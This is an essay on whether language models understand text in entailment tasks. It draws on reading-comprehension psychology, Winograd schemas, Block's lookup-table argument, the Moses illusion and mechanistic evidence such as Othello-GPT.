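Psychologists have good evidence that people cannot follow some texts without using what they already know. In 1972, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people a passage that begins "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." The passage, reprinted in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, later says that it is better to do too few things at once than too many, and that mistakes can be expensive. Its vocabulary and grammar are easy, but it makes little sense until readers know it is about washing clothes.

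In an experiment using a passage about doing laundry, some participants learned the topic before the passage, some learned it afterwards, and others never did. According to *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, those who learned it beforehand rated their comprehension much higher and remembered much more. All the participants presumably knew how to do laundry, so the difference came from having that knowledge in mind while they took in the words. *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* describes a related experiment in which background information also helped people more when they received it before a passage than afterwards.

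A reader's background knowledge can determine what they think a text is about. In a 1977 experiment, students in a physical education class thought an ambiguous passage described wrestling, while students in a music class thought it described a prison break.

In *Toward Annotating Commonsense Inferences in Text* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried to list the inferences a reader needs to follow short news stories. One story describes the morning in 1911 when the Mona Lisa "vanished" from the Louvre. Davis found 34 inferences that require common sense, and 12 of them concern the theft, the thief and his motives, although the paragraph never states that anyone stole the painting. A reader must also see that "the impossible happened" refers to the painting's disappearance, which requires knowing that museums guard their valuable works. As Davis points out, nobody would describe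 the loss of a bar of soap from the museum's washroom that way, except as a joke.

To isolate these inferences, Davis imagines a program with a complete dictionary and a perfect grasp of grammar and meaning, but no understanding of the real world or of why people communicate. This program closely resembles the prover. It would take "vanished" literally and would not infer that there was a thief. Davis warns that the sharp distinction this description assumes between linguistic and world knowledge "is imaginary".

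These examples favor the linking system over the prover, but they give little support to the memory system. Someone who knew that the topic was laundry but never heard the passage could still say that people sort clothes, wash them and put them away. Her answer would show that she understands laundry, not the passage. The Mona Lisa story is also a poor test of reading, because the theft is famous. The memory system could label "Someone stole the Mona Lisa" an entailment without seeing the story. It could do the same with "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", the hypothesis that Davis reports from the RTE data. If the story were about an invented painting in an invented museum, the linking system would still infer a theft, but the memory system would have no stored facts about the painting to recall.

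Davis also tried passages from a biology textbook and gave up on them. One required so much background knowledge that it was unclear what the text could add. This is a problem for any account that equates comprehension with applying knowledge, because a reader who already knows everything in a text may understand it best while learning nothing from it.

Winograd schemas require background knowledge, but their answers also depend on the text. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed them as a test in 2012, and Davis recommends them where a program might otherwise choose the right answer from clues in the wording. In a constructed example, "The statue did not fit in the crate because it was too big" entails that the statue was too big. If "small" replaces "big",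 the sentence entails that the crate was too small. Both versions require the same knowledge of how objects fit into containers, so only the text can determine which answer is right. Language models had largely mastered the original collection by the early 2020s, so it no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

The prover does less badly if entailment is defined strictly. It labels "Someone stole the painting" as "neutral", which is correct under a strict definition because the staff might have moved the painting without telling anyone. The label is wrong only under a looser definition, such as the one based on typical readers. People need background knowledge to follow stories whichever definition is used.

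The sentence about the statue and the crate is a more serious difficulty for the prover. Even strict entailment is a relation between the meanings of two sentences, and this sentence has no definite meaning until someone decides what "it" refers to. The prover cannot decide this from grammar, so it needs some knowledge of the world before it can apply any definition of entailment.

The prover's abilities are still not trivial. From "Ed didn't manage to remember to open the door", it has to infer that Ed did not open the door. Nairn and colleagues could not find the necessary information about verbs in any public dictionary, so they compiled it themselves. They had classified 400 of 1,250 verbs at the time, and about a third of the 400 implied something about the clause that follows.

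### Right answers from the wrong process

The arguments so far depend on finding questions that a system answers wrongly. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could answer every question sensibly and still lack intelligence because of how it produces its answers.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each later turn, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes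 that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies.

He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but only copies each one's moves against the other. Similarly, a person who knows no Chinese could memorise suitable replies and appear to speak it.

The same construction works for inference. Programmers could list every possible pair of short sentences with its correct label, and a machine could look up the answers. Unlike the memory system, this machine would change its answer whenever a change to the premise required it. If Block is right, passing every test of whether answers change correctly with the premise is not enough for understanding. His argument also doesn't depend on the definition of entailment, because the programmers could label the pairs under any definition.

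However, nobody could build the table. If the premise and hypothesis have ten words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible pairs, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still be far too many to store. A real system that labels new pairs reliably must therefore use a method that needs less storage than a table of every pair.

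Unlike Block's table, the 24-entry table of valid syllogisms from the SemEval competition lists forms of argument instead of individual arguments, so it applies to an unlimited number of sentences that its makers never considered.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, better tests of behaviour might be enough. They are certainly enough for the memory system, since changing the premise already exposes it.

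Another difficulty is that Block deliberately rules out one process without identifying the ones that qualify. He imagines Martians who behave like people but have a very different psychology, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which he thinks may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but he admits he cannot say much more. His argument therefore does not settle whether the linking system or the flexible one qualifies. Anyone who wants to disqualify either system has to explain what is wrong with how it reaches an answer.

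In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (strings of text) cannot learn its meaning. On their view, a language model that completes "Paris is in" with "France" has learned something about words but has no belief about the city. If they are right, "prior knowledge" is the wrong name for what the memory system uses.

But the objection applies equally to a linking, proving or flexible system that learned only from text, so it gives no reason to think that a language model's answer shows more understanding when it comes from the premise than from memory. *Language writ large* similarly objects that language models lack the connection between words and things that people have through their senses and movement. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues the opposite, that language models can be plausible models of how people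 understand language.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer the related argument that a model only predicts the next token and therefore does not reason. They point out that predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. A model may or may not learn to reason in order to predict such text, and the description of its training does not determine which. Nor does that description determine whether a model reads a premise or answers from memory, because next-token training rewards memory when the text repeats a familiar fact and attention to the text when it is about somebody new, such as Rosa.

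### Moses and the ark

People also answer from memory without checking the text, but nobody concludes from this that they cannot understand English. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that Erickson and Mattson, who discovered the Moses illusion, had warned participants that some questions might be faulty. People still gave the tempting answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions, despite knowing the relevant facts. The rate was 26.5% in an experiment where people judged statements true or false and the wrong name came at the beginning of the statement. The illusion disappeared when Nixon's name replaced Moses's.

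In their first experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. All the questions included "can't say" as an option. The students gave the tempting answer to 49% of the faulty questions. They evidently understood the task, because they chose "can't say" for about eight of the 20 faulty questions and only two of the 20 sound ones. Some of the errors may have come from ignorance, because this experiment did not check what each student knew, and a separate group could supply only about 70% of the facts. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

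One explanation is that people compare only part of a question with what they remember, and answer if the match is close enough. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes this as settling for a "good enough" representation of the sentence. The same habit may explain why people readily accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" and are then surprised that they cannot say what it means.

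The parallel with attestation bias is fairly close. In both cases, the answer comes from a familiar fact, even though a detail in the text should rule it out. Grzankowski and colleagues draw a similar parallel with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when the text emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

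Critics of language models can reply that a person who fails to notice the wrong name in the Moses question has had a lapse, whereas a model that answers from memory may lack the ability altogether. This distinction is sound, and the experiments suggest a test for it. Lapses should become less common when the mismatch is more obvious, as they did when Nixon replaced Moses, or when the wording draws attention to the detail. A system that answers only from memory would make the same mistake with Moses, Nixon or no name at all. GPT-3.5 was in between, since it gave considerably fewer "entailment" answers when the premises were random, but still gave many.

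Telling a reader to be careful is a less useful test, because it does not reliably help people either. A warning did not protect people from the Moses illusion, and offering them money helped only a little. So when McKenna and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether statements were true hardly changed its answers, that does not necessarily mean the model was unable to comply.

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a general form of the argument from failure. A system with an ability should succeed wherever that ability is sufficient, so a failure should lower one's confidence that the system has it. They accept this in principle but warn that a failure can have other causes. For example, a model may miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of ten letters, which is closer to a problem with perception than with reasoning.

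They also ask which features of human performance are part of an ability and which merely accompany it in people. Belief bias seems only to accompany understanding, so we can't conclude that the prover fails to understand because it lacks this bias, or that a person understands because she has it.

The comparison with people shows that answering from memory is compatible with understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model understands. People who don't notice that the question names Moses instead of Noah can still retell the story, explain what an ark is and correct themselves when someone points out the name. A model's errors can be treated as lapses only if there is similar evidence that the model understands.

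Evidence from such questions has changed as models have improved. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) used the Moses question and new ones like it, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. According to its full title, the human-like errors disappeared in GPT-4. But *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that models still had trouble rejecting false assumptions in questions that mentioned well-known politicians. Success on the familiar examples evidently did not extend to every question with a false assumption.

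The argument from human error depends partly on how one defines entailment. Someone who accepts that roses are flowers because roses need water is mistaken if the premises have to support the conclusion, but right if the conclusion only has to be very likely. The other part of the argument, that people who make such mistakes still understand what they read, relies on the ordinary meaning of "understand" and does not depend on how entailment is defined.

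### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Perhaps these positions conflict only because each treats understanding as a single thing. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who surveyed the debate in 2023, called for research into distinct modes of understanding with different strengths and limitations. *The Singleton Fallacy*, named for the assumption that meaning and understanding are uniform, argues that knowing the structure of language can count as one type of understanding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour, but also argues that models with no connection to the world outside text lack understanding.

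In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) connect three kinds of understanding with processes that researchers can look for inside a model. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as when a reader recognises Paris in both "the French capital" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower". One example is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers steered the model along this direction, it kept bringing conversations back to the bridge and described itself as the bridge.

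State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Paris is in France. It can be static, as with a stored fact, or dynamic, as when a reader tracks a changing situation. Principled understanding means grasping the rule that unites many facts. For example, the rule that anyone in part of a place is also in the whole place applies to Rosa in Paris and to any other traveller in any city.

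The best evidence for the dynamic kind comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many pieces, so a player can't tell whose piece is on a square just from who played there. The researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still chose legal moves in them. They could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to change a piece, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

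Reading a premise requires something similar, because the reader has to build up a situation from the text and answer from it. But Othello is a small, closed world, so the result does not show that larger models keep track of ordinary stories equally well. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its board representation near the end of a game, and the researchers suspected that simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can contain both sophisticated and crude processes, and that the useful question is which of them carries out a particular task.

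Applying this to the imagined systems tells us more than a plain yes or no would. The memory system may have conceptual and static understanding of Paris, but it does not understand the text about Rosa. The prover understands the text but not the city, since it can work out many consequences of a sentence about Paris without knowing what or where Paris is. The linking system understands both the text and the city as long as the text agrees with its stored facts.

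Many ordinary texts conflict with real-world facts. In a constructed example, "Anna thinks that Paris is in Italy. She has just heard that Rosa is in Paris" suggests that Anna thinks Rosa is in Italy. The linking system cannot set the real location aside, so it would infer that Anna thinks Rosa is in France. It would make similar mistakes with novels, thought experiments and reports of other people's errors. This is a good reason to think that understanding texts in general requires the flexible system's ability to set known facts aside, however "entails" is defined.

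People can set aside what they know only imperfectly. In *Expecting the unexpected*, readers of unrealistic scenarios at first relied more on real-world knowledge than on the context, and the influence of the context appeared only towards the end. A model that sometimes fails to set a fact aside may have the same ability to a lesser degree.

A sceptic could object that this approach makes understanding too easy to attribute, because one can always invent a kind that a given system has. The objection has some force against Li, Teng and colleagues (2026). In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, they hope to get past the dispute over "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching" by proposing that models build their own form of understanding from the text they learn from. No experiment could show that a model lacks this form of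 understanding unless someone specifies what a system that has it can and cannot do. The objection applies less to Beckmann and Queloz, who name particular abilities and describe the internal evidence for each.

The definition of entailment determines which kinds of understanding a label tests, though not how many kinds there are. Under a strict definition, a label tests what a reader can get from the words alone, while under NIST's rule it also tests whether the reader can connect the words with facts. If the known facts are held fixed, the memory system can also get credit for knowing geography.
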